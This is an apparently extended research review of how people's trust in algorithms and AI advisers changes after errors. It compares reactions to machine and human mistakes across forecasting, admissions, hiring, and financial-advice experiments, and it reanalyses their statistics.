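The pharmacists' ratio of 5.3, which ignores the direction of the changes, is probably too high, because the averages that take direction into account add up to an implausibly large loss of trust. In the block where the system's judgement was always visible, trust rose by at most 2.1 points on average after a correct output and fell by at least 12.8 after a wrong one, whether or not the prescription contained the right pills. A block contained about 79 correct outputs and 21 wrong ones, so the rises would total at most 169 points and the falls at least 268, a net loss of at least 99 points on a 100-point scale.

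The reported ratio is probably too high because Kim and colleagues excluded changes more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose some pharmacists dropped their rating from 80 to 20 after an error and raised it back to 80 after the next correct output. If the exclusion removed more of these rises than of these drops, the average rise would be too small. With all the changes included, the ratio was probably nearer 4, the value the odds rule gives for someone who expects the system to be right 80% of the time.

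The sizes of the changes are harder to justify. The learner who starts with no opinion and sees 100 outputs from a system that is right 79% of the time would lose 2.5 points of trust after an average error and gain 0.9 after an average success. The pharmacists' trust fell at least five times as much after errors, and it also rose more after successes. They seem to have reacted too strongly to both, as if each trial were much stronger evidence about the system than it was. Their reactions weakened with experience, as they should have, but only slowly, with each further error changing trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before.

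Some of this excess may come from how the study measured trust. A pharmacist who has just seen the system fail may rate how it did on that prescription, not how well it will do in future. The drops in trust also varied widely (mean 15.8 points, standard deviation 23.6), so a minority of very large drops must have raised the average. The study did not examine whether a drop in trust changed what the pharmacists did on the next prescription.

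As with the pictures, an error reduced trust more when the person had been right. Trust fell by about 18 points when the system wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right pills, but by about 11 when it silently agreed with a pharmacist who had wrongly rejected them. This comparison was exploratory because the pharmacists' decisions determined which trials were in each group, and the true difference could be from about 1 to 14 points. The interruption may also have annoyed the pharmacists.

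Outside the experiment, the system was right 98.5% of the time, but Kim and colleagues chose images on which it would err more often so that they had enough failures to study. Someone who expected 98.5% accuracy should lose about 66 times as much trust after an error as they gain after a correct output. A pharmacist who used the system at work could therefore react far more lopsidedly than anyone in these experiments and still be updating correctly.

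## Admissions and airline forecasts: the algorithm aversion experiments

The pharmacists and drone operators saw only machines make errors, so their ratings can't show whether they would have forgiven a person more easily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) compared reactions to a statistical model and a human forecaster. They begin with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work late. They suggest that most people would shrug off this mistake but would lose confidence in a GPS that made it. They hypothesized that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in human forecasters after seeing both make the same mistake, and that this helps explain algorithm aversion.

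### Five experiments with a paid choice

In Study 1, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They received application data on real past students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and estimated each student's success as a percentile among classmates. They also read that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts from the same data.

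Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. The "human" group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true percentile after each. The "model" group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true percentiles but made none of their own. The "both" group made forecasts and saw how they and the model had done. The control group had no practice. Everyone then chose once whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

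In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters' results, and the payment rule varied. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw or made ten practice forecasts and then bet on a single paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 repeated Study 1, except that each participant chose between the model and a person from Study 1 instead of between the model and themselves. Before choosing, they saw the same practice results that this person had seen.

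| Study | Participants | Task | Human forecaster | Model's average error | Human's average error | Average bonus, model / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | Participant | 22.1 | 26.6 | $1.78 / $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | Students | Participant | 22.6 | 28.6 | $1.77 / $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | States | Participant | 4.5 | 8.9 | $0.48 / $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | States | Participant | 4.3 | 8.3 | $0.49 / $0.30 |
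| 4 | 354 | Students | Another person | 22.0 | 26.6 | $1.79 / $1.38 |

The errors are in percentiles for the students and in ranks for the states. The model was more accurate than the participants in every study, but its admissions forecasts were not very accurate. If the students' true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who guessed 50 every time would have been off by 25 on average, which is only slightly worse than the model and slightly better than the participants. The airline model did much better, with about half the participants' error.

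### How many people bet on the model

Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the exact numbers for Studies 1 and 3b.

| Feedback before the choice | Bet on the model, Study 1 | Bet on the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
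| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

With the groups combined, seeing the model's results cut the share of participants who bet on it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Seeing the results of their own forecasts made no reliable difference in either study, although those forecasts were worse than the model's.

Studies 3a and 4 showed the same pattern. Their published test statistics imply that people who saw both forecasters bet on the model less often than people who had not seen its results, by at most 13 percentage points in Study 3a and 24 in Study 4. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b, a larger repeat of Study 3a, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect therefore seems real on both tasks but much larger on the admissions task, where the model fell further short of what people might have hoped for.

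### Confidence in the model and in the human

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. For each forecaster, the table compares the control group's ratings with those of the group that received feedback on that forecaster only. It gives the fall in confidence in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Study | Confidence in the model, no feedback / feedback | Fall | Confidence in the human, no feedback / feedback | Fall |
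|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 / 2.49 | 0.70 SD | 2.70 / 2.47 | 0.31 SD |
| 3a | 3.40 / 3.34 | 0.07 SD | 2.85 / 2.90 | −0.06 SD |
| 3b | 3.75 / 3.34 | 0.55 SD | 2.92 / 2.78 | 0.17 SD |
| 4 | 3.30 / 2.86 | 0.57 SD | 3.11 / 2.79 | 0.45 SD |

Dietvorst and colleagues used all four groups to test whether each fall in confidence differed from zero. Confidence in the model fell significantly in all of these studies, but confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4. They did not test whether the two falls differed. Without that test, the pattern is weak evidence that confidence fell more for the model than for the human, because one fall can be statistically significant while a slightly smaller one is not.

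The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough version of the missing test. In the groups that saw one forecaster, ratings of the model fell more than ratings of the human by 0.32 points in Study 1, 0.11 in Study 3a, 0.27 in Study 3b and 0.12 in Study 4. Only the difference in Study 3b is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the one in Study 1 is borderline. The average, weighted toward the more precise studies, is 0.23 points, with a margin of error of about 0.13. This treats a control participant's two ratings as independent. So there was probably a gap between machine and human, but it was small on a scale of 1 to 5.

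Most of this evidence comes from people rating themselves. Someone who stays confident in their own forecasts after 15 poor ones may be protecting their self-image rather than being lenient towards people in general. In Study 4, where the human was a stranger, confidence in the model and the stranger fell by similar amounts. But if the people who saw both forecasters are included, confidence fell by 0.43 points for the model and 0.18 for the stranger, a difference that is less likely to be chance (p of about 0.03).

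Confidence in the model also started higher, so it had further to fall. In Study 1, the larger fall brought it about level with people's confidence in themselves. People who had seen only the model ended up with a confidence of 2.49 in it, and those who had seen only their own forecasts ended up with 2.47 in themselves. The model was the better forecaster, so confidence in it should have stayed somewhat higher even if people had learned that both were poor.

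The human forecaster made larger errors than the algorithm, which makes people's lasting confidence in the human more striking. But it also means that the experiments don't directly test the claim about identical errors. Vignettes that attribute the same mistake to either a person or a machine come closer to testing it.

### A run of misses, without a comparison group of successes

Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts of varying quality rather than one isolated error, and no group saw only good forecasts. The experiments did not measure how much a success raises confidence, so they give no asymmetry ratio.

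Study 1 paid a bonus for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, which can serve as a definition of success. The average bonuses imply that the model succeeded 17.8% of the time and the participants 13.8%. Someone who watched 15 of the model's forecasts would typically have seen about 3 successes and 12 failures.

Without feedback, people expected the model to succeed 46.5% of the time, far more often than it did. The odds rule gives an asymmetry ratio of 0.87 for that expectation, so someone updating correctly would at first react slightly less to a failure than to a success. They would still lose a lot of trust over the 15 forecasts because failures were so common. A large fall in confidence here therefore doesn't show that people gave each failure extra weight.

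The next table compares people's estimates of the forecasters' performance with the actual figures. The last column shows how far each estimate fell after feedback, as a share of the fall needed to make it accurate.

| Estimate | No feedback | After feedback | Actual | Share of the error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, model's success rate | 46.5% | 28.2% | 17.8% | 64% |
| Study 1, own success rate | 37.0% | 27.2% | 13.8% | 42% |
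| Study 4, model's success rate | 52.9% | 37.5% | 17.9% | 44% |
| Study 4, other person's success rate | 45.2% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 27% |
| Study 3b, states the model ranks perfectly, of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 62% |
| Study 3b, states the participant ranks perfectly, of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 57% |

People overestimated both the model and the human forecaster before feedback, and still did afterward, so on these measures they did not overreact to the model's errors. They corrected more of their error about the model than about the human. The gap between the two in these studies therefore came at least as much from learning too slowly about people as from judging machines harshly.

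Under the Beta model, the average estimate of the forecasting model's success rate in Study 1 changed as much as Bayes' rule would predict for someone whose initial opinion carried the weight of about 9 observed forecasts. For participants' estimates of their own success rate, the figure is about 20. Holding firmer opinions about oneself isn't unreasonable in general, but few participants can have had much experience of predicting business students' percentiles.

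People could justify discounting their own early errors if practice improved their forecasts. In Studies 2 to 4, participants rated the human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. But people hardly improved on these tasks. Their average error in Study 1 was 26.7 percentiles in the practice rounds and 26.6 in the paid ones, and in Study 3b it was 8.3 ranks in both.

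Participants answered these questions after choosing a forecaster, and in Studies 1 and 4 after the ten paid forecasts as well, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice. People in the control groups had also seen the model's forecasts by then, but not whether those forecasts were right.

### Why the choice was still a mistake

Participants were right to lower their confidence in the model, but betting on the human cost them an average of 40 cents over ten forecasts in Study 1 and about 20 cents on a single forecast in Study 3b.

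People who had seen only the model bet in line with their stated beliefs. In Study 1, they expected the model to succeed 28.2% of the time and themselves 32.7%. They had learned that the model was worse than they had hoped, but they had no direct evidence about their own performance. Their mistake was failing to infer that the task was hard. If a model built on hundreds of past students succeeds so rarely, a newcomer with the same data should not expect to do better. Yet their estimate of their own success rate was only about 4 percentage points below the control group's.

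Rejecting the model is harder to defend among people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform. Across the five studies, 610 of these 741 people (83%) saw the model make the smaller average error during practice. That share was at least 90% in the airline studies but only about two thirds in Study 1, where the published tests imply that 61 of 90 people saw the model do better. The same tests imply that 19 of those 61 (31%) bet on the model, compared with only 2 of the other 29, all of whom had seen themselves do at least as well as the model.

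So people did pay attention to the comparison, but even those who saw the model do better bet on it about half as often as people who had not seen its results. In Study 3b, where the model's advantage was much larger, 45% of those who saw it do better bet on it, compared with 57% of those who had not seen its results. The same difference in the smaller Study 3a could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

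Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain this. The people in Study 1 who saw both forecasters estimated, on average, success rates of 36.7% for the model and 31.6% for themselves, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Some of them must have believed they were better, despite the averages. But Dietvorst and colleagues found, across all five studies, that most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human. Many seem to have relied on human judgment by default unless they had a reason not to.

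Study 2 shows that reliance on a model can change without any change in trust. One group earned money for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the other groups had. They were more confident in themselves than people under the stricter payment rules (3.20 against 2.67) and about equally confident in the model (2.84 against 2.73), but they bet on the model less often. Someone looking only at the bets could have mistaken this difference for a stronger reaction to the model's errors.

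Participants in the original experiments also had to bet on the algorithm's forecasts entirely or not at all. In a follow-up by the same team, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people used an imperfect algorithm more often when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only a little. Each participant in the original experiments also chose just once, unlike a patient who decides each day whether to accept an algorithm's insulin doses.

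### A preference for forecasters who are sometimes perfect

Dietvorst later proposed an explanation that does not assume people are especially intolerant of machine errors. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that each additional unit of forecasting error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12, according to an account by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

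People with this attitude will sometimes prefer a worse forecaster. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, so the algorithm is better. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the average displeasure is 2 with the algorithm and about 1.6 with the person. Someone who feels this way will choose the person, accepting the bad misses for the chance of a perfect forecast.

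Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Given two models with the same average performance, people preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, although it was more likely to be far off. They would pay extra for it even when it did not raise their expected earnings. In other studies, participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. As the outcome became harder to predict, more of them chose their own predictions, even if they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

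This could explain why seeing the model's results changed people's bets in the 2015 experiments. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, so it looked attractive to anyone hoping for a perfect forecast. After feedback showed that perfect forecasts were rare, an unpredictable human may have seemed more likely to make one.

The earlier data fit this account only partly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey rejected a similar explanation because, in every group they asked, people on average thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. However, the explanation could still account for part of the effect. Among the 795 people in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely to be perfect, 63% bet on it if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had, a difference of 8 points compared with about 15 in the whole sample.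 Beliefs about perfection may therefore account for nearly half of the effect, although this is uncertain because seeing the results also influenced who held those beliefs.

Even someone who cared only about near-perfect forecasts should have bet on the model. The payment rules in Studies 1 and 3b rewarded close forecasts and paid nothing for distant ones, and bets on the model still earned more.

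There is some evidence against diminishing sensitivity itself. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* reports a representative survey about the errors people would accept from algorithms in three areas, and an analysis of the answers found no sign of diminishing sensitivity. But the survey measured how many wrong decisions people would accept, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far a forecast misses. Each further increase in a forecast's error might well bother people less, even if they object equally to every wrongful refusal of credit.

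People may also be comparing the algorithm with a performance goal instead of with the human forecaster. In another experiment described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst's interpretation is that people start from human judgment and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. This fits the 2015 participants who were equally confident in both forecasters and chose the human. It would also make seeing an algorithm's errors for the first time unusually damaging, since that is when people discover that it misses the goal.

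### Attempts to repeat the result

Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021, as *Selecting a study for replication* notes. They used the same task, model and online platform, with 438 people in the two groups that repeated the original conditions. Of those who received no feedback, 67% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen its results and their own. This drop of about 20 points was larger than the original 13, mainly because more people in the group without feedback chose the algorithm than in the original study. Since no group saw only one forecaster's results, the replication can't separate the effect of seeing the algorithm's errors from the effect of people seeing their own.

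Jung and Seiter also gave some participants only 12 seconds to make each forecast. About 56% of them chose the algorithm after feedback. They were less confident in their own forecasts than people without the time limit, but their confidence in the algorithm did not differ significantly. As in Study 2, the choice depended on how people judged the alternative to the algorithm.

In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) report a partial replication with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants predicted the future performance of software engineers, supposedly to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Of the 158 people who had no practice rounds, 47 (30%) handed the task to the algorithm, compared with 19 of the 130 (15%) who first saw its forecasts and the true scores in ten practice rounds. Maasland and Weißmüller describe the effect as a third of the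 original size.

Here the algorithm was about as accurate as the participants, with an average error of 20.0 points against 20.7, so people who refused it lost very little accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that seeing an algorithm's results makes people less willing to use it, but it provides little evidence about whether they reject a superior one. Only half of the 574 people who started the study finished it, and fewer finished in the group with practice rounds. If those who dropped out differed in their attitude to algorithms, the comparison could be misleading.

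The evidence is more mixed on whether people stop relying on a machine faster than on a human adviser. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found that people had no general preference for human advice, but that after bad advice they reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, could not confirm such a difference. Their 87 participants decided how high to stack sandbags against a flood, using identical water-level forecasts from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The next nine were good. Right after the error, participants did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and over the later rounds their use of the algorithm's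 advice grew more than their use of the expert's.

The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The design may also have weakened participants' reaction to a bad forecast, because they could see each adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods alongside every forecast. That record made one bad forecast easier to recognise as an exception than in the original experiments, where people had only the practice rounds to go by.

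## The same mistake made by a person and by a machine

A written scenario can attribute exactly the same error to a person or to a machine, which the 2015 forecasting studies did not do.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 594 US residents a scenario about college admissions. A state commission takes 100 old applications, including 30 from students who failed to graduate, and asks either an admissions officer or an algorithm to pick out those 30. The officer or algorithm misses 16. Picking 30 names at random would miss 21 on average, so this result is poor but better than guessing.

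The scenario also varied which method was usual. Some participants read that human officers had done the job for ten years, that 85% of the field used them and that the college depended on them. Others read the same about algorithms. Participants then rated how serious the mistake was and how much they worried about continued use of the method, each from 1 to 6. The two ratings were closely related, so Tariq and colleagues averaged them.

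When humans usually did the task, participants rated the algorithm's error 5.01 on average and the human's 4.23. When algorithms usually did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank from 0.78 points to 0.31, a change that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.01). A second study, with 605 people, used a factory scenario in which an analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. The gap was about 0.7 points when human analysts usually did the task and 0.2 when algorithms did.

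Tariq and colleagues call this alternate aversion, the tendency to judge an error more harshly when it comes from the alternative to the usual method. The label fits ratings of human errors better than ratings of algorithmic ones. In the admissions study, about four fifths of the narrowing in the gap came from harsher ratings of the human's error, and the rest came from milder ratings of the algorithm's. In both studies, some of the gap remained even when algorithms were the usual method, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain it.

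There could be a good reason to take an algorithm's error more seriously than an officer's, since a flawed algorithm may affect every college that uses it, while an officer's poor judgment affects one. That reason should carry more weight when most colleges use algorithms, but participants rated the algorithm's error slightly less serious in that case.

### Keeping or replacing the one that erred

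Participants also said whether the college or company should keep its usual method, and chose between humans and algorithms for future use. The table shows their support for whichever had made the mistake, with the figure for algorithms first.

| Scenario and usual method | Severity and concern, 1–6 | Support for keeping the one that erred, 1–6 | Still chose the one that erred |
|---|---|---|---|
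| Admissions, humans usual | 5.01 / 4.23 | 1.86 / 3.62 | 11% / 55% |
| Admissions, algorithms usual | 4.91 / 4.60 | 3.03 / 2.48 | 19% / 18% |
| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 5.36 / 4.68 | 1.59 / 3.54 | 6% / 48% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 5.16 / 4.93 | 2.77 / 1.88 | 31% / 7% |

The usual method affected participants' choices much more than it affected their severity ratings. When the usual method was a human, participants were far more willing to stay with a human who had made a mistake than with an algorithm that had made one. When the usual method was an algorithm, participants in both studies were more willing to keep the algorithm after a mistake than the human. For future use, they chose the two about equally often in the admissions study and favoured the algorithm in the loudspeaker study. They still rated the algorithm's mistake as more serious.

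People could make these choices without being lenient towards the usual method. The scenario said that the college or company depended on it, so replacing it would be costly. Its popularity was also evidence of quality. Participants knew how only one method had done on the test, and they could reasonably suspect that a method hardly anyone uses would do worse. The question about keeping the usual method also meant something different for a person than for a machine. The human was a named employee, Jordan Taylor, and someone may be reluctant to dismiss an employee even without much confidence in their work.

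Another problem is that every participant read about an error. If people already preferred human admissions officers, they would keep an erring officer more readily than an erring algorithm even if the error lowered their opinion of both by the same amount. The machine-human gap, strictly defined, is the difference between the two drops in opinion, and measuring it would have required a group that read about no error. The severity rating is less open to this objection because it concerns the mistake itself, but half of the combined score comes from the question about continued use.

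### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is also the usual explanation for why people react more harshly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. Dzindolet and colleagues argued in 2003 that a machine's first error damages trust so much because it shows people that the machine is not perfect. Madhavan and Wiegmann built a broader comparison of trust in people and machines on this idea in 2007. Langer, König and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that people expect a machine to do its job almost perfectly and to behave the same way every time, but expect other people to be imperfect and adaptable. People can therefore excuse a person's mistake as a lapse, while they see a machine's mistake as a sign of a defect that will recur.

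The expectation that machines are highly accurate is the less important of the two parts of the explanation. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 99% of the time and a person 90%, and holds each opinion as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers from that source. Under the Beta model, one error lowers the estimate by 9.0 percentage points for the machine and 8.2 for the person. One success raises it by 0.1 points for the machine and 0.9 for the person. The higher expectation therefore changes the asymmetry ratio a great deal, mainly by shrinking the gain after a success, but it explains little of the difference between how people react to a machine's error and a person's.

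Someone who believes that machines either work or are broken, and that people are generally competent but fallible, should lose much more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. For example, the expected reliability of the untested aid described earlier, which might have been installed incorrectly, fell from 97% to 73% after a single mistake. Losing more trust in the machine would be a correct response to those beliefs, although the beliefs might be wrong.

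This reasoning applies less well to the admissions scenario, where participants knew that the officer or algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students. They did not have to guess from a single mistake whether something was broken.

Prahl and Van Swol's finding in *Understanding algorithm aversion* matches the schema's main prediction. Bad advice reduced people's use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) describe the design in *To err is human, not algorithmic*. Participants made 14 forecasts about the running of hospital operating rooms, such as the average length of an operation, with advice from either a computer or a human, and their accuracy affected their pay. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. The experiment measured people's use of advice before and after the error, which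 makes it better evidence of a gap than ratings of a scenario. The result would also fit alternate aversion if people were used to getting such advice from humans.

Prahl's (2018) dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, which includes this experiment and two later ones, gives some support to that second reading. People again judged automated advisers more harshly after bad advice, and the effect was stronger when the machine had replaced a human adviser and so was the newcomer.

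### What people hold against an algorithm

Renier and colleagues asked about a wider range of reactions. Their participants read about John, whom either a human or an algorithm had wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage, with mild or severe consequences. The researchers recruited 880 people and analyzed the answers of the 709 who passed checks on whether they were paying attention and knew who had made the error. All answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

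| Reaction | Algorithm erred | Human erred | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the error | 2.59 | 2.81 | 0.4 |
| Negative feelings | 3.21 | 3.04 | 0.2 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 | 0.6 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 | 0.9 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 | 0.3 |
| Stop using it / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 | 0.9 |

People found the algorithm's error less acceptable than the same error by a person, but the difference was modest. Whether the decision maker was a human or an algorithm accounted for only about 2% of the variation in acceptance. The gap did not differ significantly with the severity of the consequences or with whether the decision was about a job or a mortgage.

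The large difference in the last row is hard to interpret, because firing someone takes away their income and switching off a program does not. On blame and accountability, by contrast, participants held the human more responsible, so measuring only blame would have suggested that people are harder on humans. Participants also supported improving the algorithm (4.64) more strongly than training the human (4.17), which doesn't suggest that they saw the algorithm's defect as permanent.

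Renier and colleagues also tested the schema more directly. Some participants read that the algorithm generally performed better than humans, and others that it performed about as well. If an error is worse when it violates high expectations, people in the first group should have reacted more strongly. But the two groups found the error about equally acceptable (p = 0.52) and felt equally negative about it (p = 0.90).

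Langer and colleagues tried something similar by warning some participants that a source usually did good work but that errors were always possible. According to the schema, the warning should have softened the reaction to a machine's failure, but trust in the machine fell further among people who had read the warning. This is weak evidence against the schema because the warning had not lowered people's initial trust, so it may not have changed what they expected, and because the result mostly disappeared when the researchers included people who had misremembered details of the experiment.

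Other findings count against the schema as a general account. In the 2015 admissions study, people without feedback expected the model's forecasts to succeed less than half the time. In Chung and Yang's study of a threat detector, the people with the most persistent distrust had the lowest expectations of machines. Some people may well expect perfection, but there is little evidence that this expectation causes most of the gap.

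### A biased shortlist

The main experiment by Langer and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. Its 121 participants, mostly psychology students in Germany, imagined hiring trainees for an insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, a colleague or an automated system gave them a shortlist of applicants. The company's stated goals included diversity, but in rounds five to eight the shortlists consisted mostly of men, although about half the applicants were women. Before round nine, participants read an apology and an assurance that the problem had been solved.

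Participants initially trusted the colleague more than the system. The biased shortlists lowered trust in the colleague more than trust in the system, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations of the changes in trust. Trust in the colleague also recovered more after the apology.

Participants' decisions did not show the same difference. They accepted 73% of the colleague's shortlists in the first four rounds and 27% of the biased ones, compared with 69% and 28% for the system. But these decisions may be a poor measure of trust in the source, because participants could see every applicant on the list and reject a biased shortlist whoever had produced it.

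The simplest way to reconcile this result with the others is that trust falls further when it starts higher. The colleague began with more trust than the system, just as the model began with more trust in the 2015 forecasting studies. That could explain the result for trust, but not the ratings of trustworthiness, which combined ability, integrity and benevolence. The colleague and the system started with similar ratings (p = 0.92), but the colleague's fell further and ended up below the system's.

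The separate ratings make the problem clearer.

| Rating | Higher at the start | Fell further after the biased shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Colleague | Colleague |
| Ability | Colleague | Colleague |
| Integrity | System | Colleague |

Integrity here meant making unbiased and objective decisions. The colleague's rating fell more than the system's, even though the system's started higher and had further to fall. Starting levels may therefore contribute to the difference, but they can't account for all of it.

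A better explanation is that people may infer prejudice when a colleague keeps leaving women off the shortlists, but are less likely to attribute such a motive to software. This fits Renier and colleagues' finding that people blamed humans more than machines, and research showing that dishonest acts count for more than honest ones in judgments of character. Leniency towards the machine could therefore be a mistake, because a system that has learned to favour men will keep doing so without any motive, and the applicants it rejects are no better off than if a prejudiced person had rejected them.

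People are not always harder on machines for inaccuracy and on humans for moral failings. In *Investigating the Effect of Trust Manipulations on Affect over Time* (Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020), 97 people lent money to a partner in a computer game. The partner, either a man or a small robot, promised to return the loan with half of any profit. In some games, the partner paid back less than promised in two rounds. Participants' negative feelings then rose more steeply if the partner was the robot, even though breaking a promise looks more like a moral failing than an inaccurate forecast does.

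That experiment measured feelings rather than trust, and only 49 people met a partner who broke the promise. The comparison was also uneven because the robot's introduction warned that it might put its own interests first. The warning should have made the broken promise less surprising, but it may also have made the robot less likeable from the start.

### One loss from a financial adviser

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, measured trust before and after a single error. They recruited 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds. Everyone received good advice in the first of three rounds. In the second, some received good advice again, while others learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each round.

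The error lowered trust substantially. Whether advice was good or bad accounted for about 14% of the relevant variation in how trust changed over the rounds (eta squared = 0.141). In a second analysis, trust was about 0.95 points lower after the error than it would have been after another piece of good advice. Among people who received good advice throughout, trust rose by only 0.28 points between the first and third rounds.

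The figure of 0.141 combines participants who had a human adviser with those who had an AI adviser, so it describes a reaction to bad financial advice in general. Of the 194 people who received bad advice, 97 got it from a human and 97 from an AI system. Han and Ko nevertheless present the result as evidence that trust in AI is especially sensitive to errors and follows a different pattern from trust between people.

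The effect of the error did not detectably depend on whether the adviser was a person or a machine. This interaction, which is the relevant test of the machine-human gap, had an eta squared of 0.006 for trust, 0.004 for satisfaction and 0.003 for people's intention to keep using the adviser. None of these differed reliably from zero.

However, the study can't rule out a moderate gap. Its margin of error for the overall effect on trust was about 0.22 points. Comparing the effect between two halves of the sample roughly doubles that margin, so the study could have missed a gap of 0.4 points in either direction, which is nearly half the size of the overall effect.

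A difference in initial trust would have added little to any gap between the AI and the human here. In a separate study of 189 people, Han and Ko found higher initial trust in the AI adviser (4.79) than in a human expert (4.44). If people lose trust in proportion to how far it starts above the bottom of the scale, they should lose about 10% more trust in the AI. On a fall of around one point, that is a difference of only 0.1 points, far too small for this experiment to detect.

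The loss of trust also didn't last. By the third round, people who had seen an error and received an explanation trusted their adviser more than in the first round (4.75 against 4.50). Among those who received no explanation, trust was at least back to its earlier level (4.73 against 4.55).

### Preferring a source and reacting to its errors

Many more studies have tested whether people prefer humans or AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. In other tasks, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

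These figures describe how people rate or choose between the two, not how an error changes that preference. Suppose people rate a human adviser half a standard deviation above an AI adviser, and the same error by each lowers both ratings equally. The preference for the human is large, but the machine-human gap in reactions to the error is zero. Now suppose the AI adviser starts 0.3 standard deviations ahead and the error leaves the two level. The average preference over the experiment still favours AI, although people reacted more strongly to its error.

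The meta-analysis covers several studies in which people saw errors, including those by Dietvorst, Prahl and Van Swol, Renier, Langer and their colleagues. But the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* does not list having seen an error among the factors tested as possible influences on preference. The averages therefore combine results from before and after an error with results from studies that had no errors.

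The same distinction applies to an older finding that seems to contradict algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites work by Jaap Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. They still preferred the system after seeing it err. This shows that people can keep preferring a machine after it errs, but they could have done so even if the error reduced their trust in the machine more than it would have reduced their trust in a person.

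The meta-analysis can help predict where trust starts. Choosing job applicants seems to call for personal treatment, and Langer's participants began with less trust in the system. Choosing an investment fund looks more like calculation, and Han and Ko's participants began with more trust in the AI adviser. Even these predictions are rough. When eight outliers are excluded, a new study of a task well suited to AI would have about an 80% chance of finding an effect between −0.14 and 0.67. The negative part of that range means that people would sometimes prefer humans even for such a task.

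### How large and how stable the gap is

The next table puts the main comparisons on a common scale, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people reacted more strongly to the machine's error than to the human's. The standard deviations are of the ratings, except for Langer and colleagues, where they are of the changes in trust.

| Study | Reaction measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues, humans usual | Severity and concern | 0.7 and 0.8 |
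| Tariq and colleagues, algorithms usual | Severity and concern | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Renier and colleagues | Refusal to accept the error | 0.4 |
| Langer and colleagues | Fall in trust after biased shortlists | −0.7 |
| Han and Ko | Fall in trust after one loss | No reliable difference |

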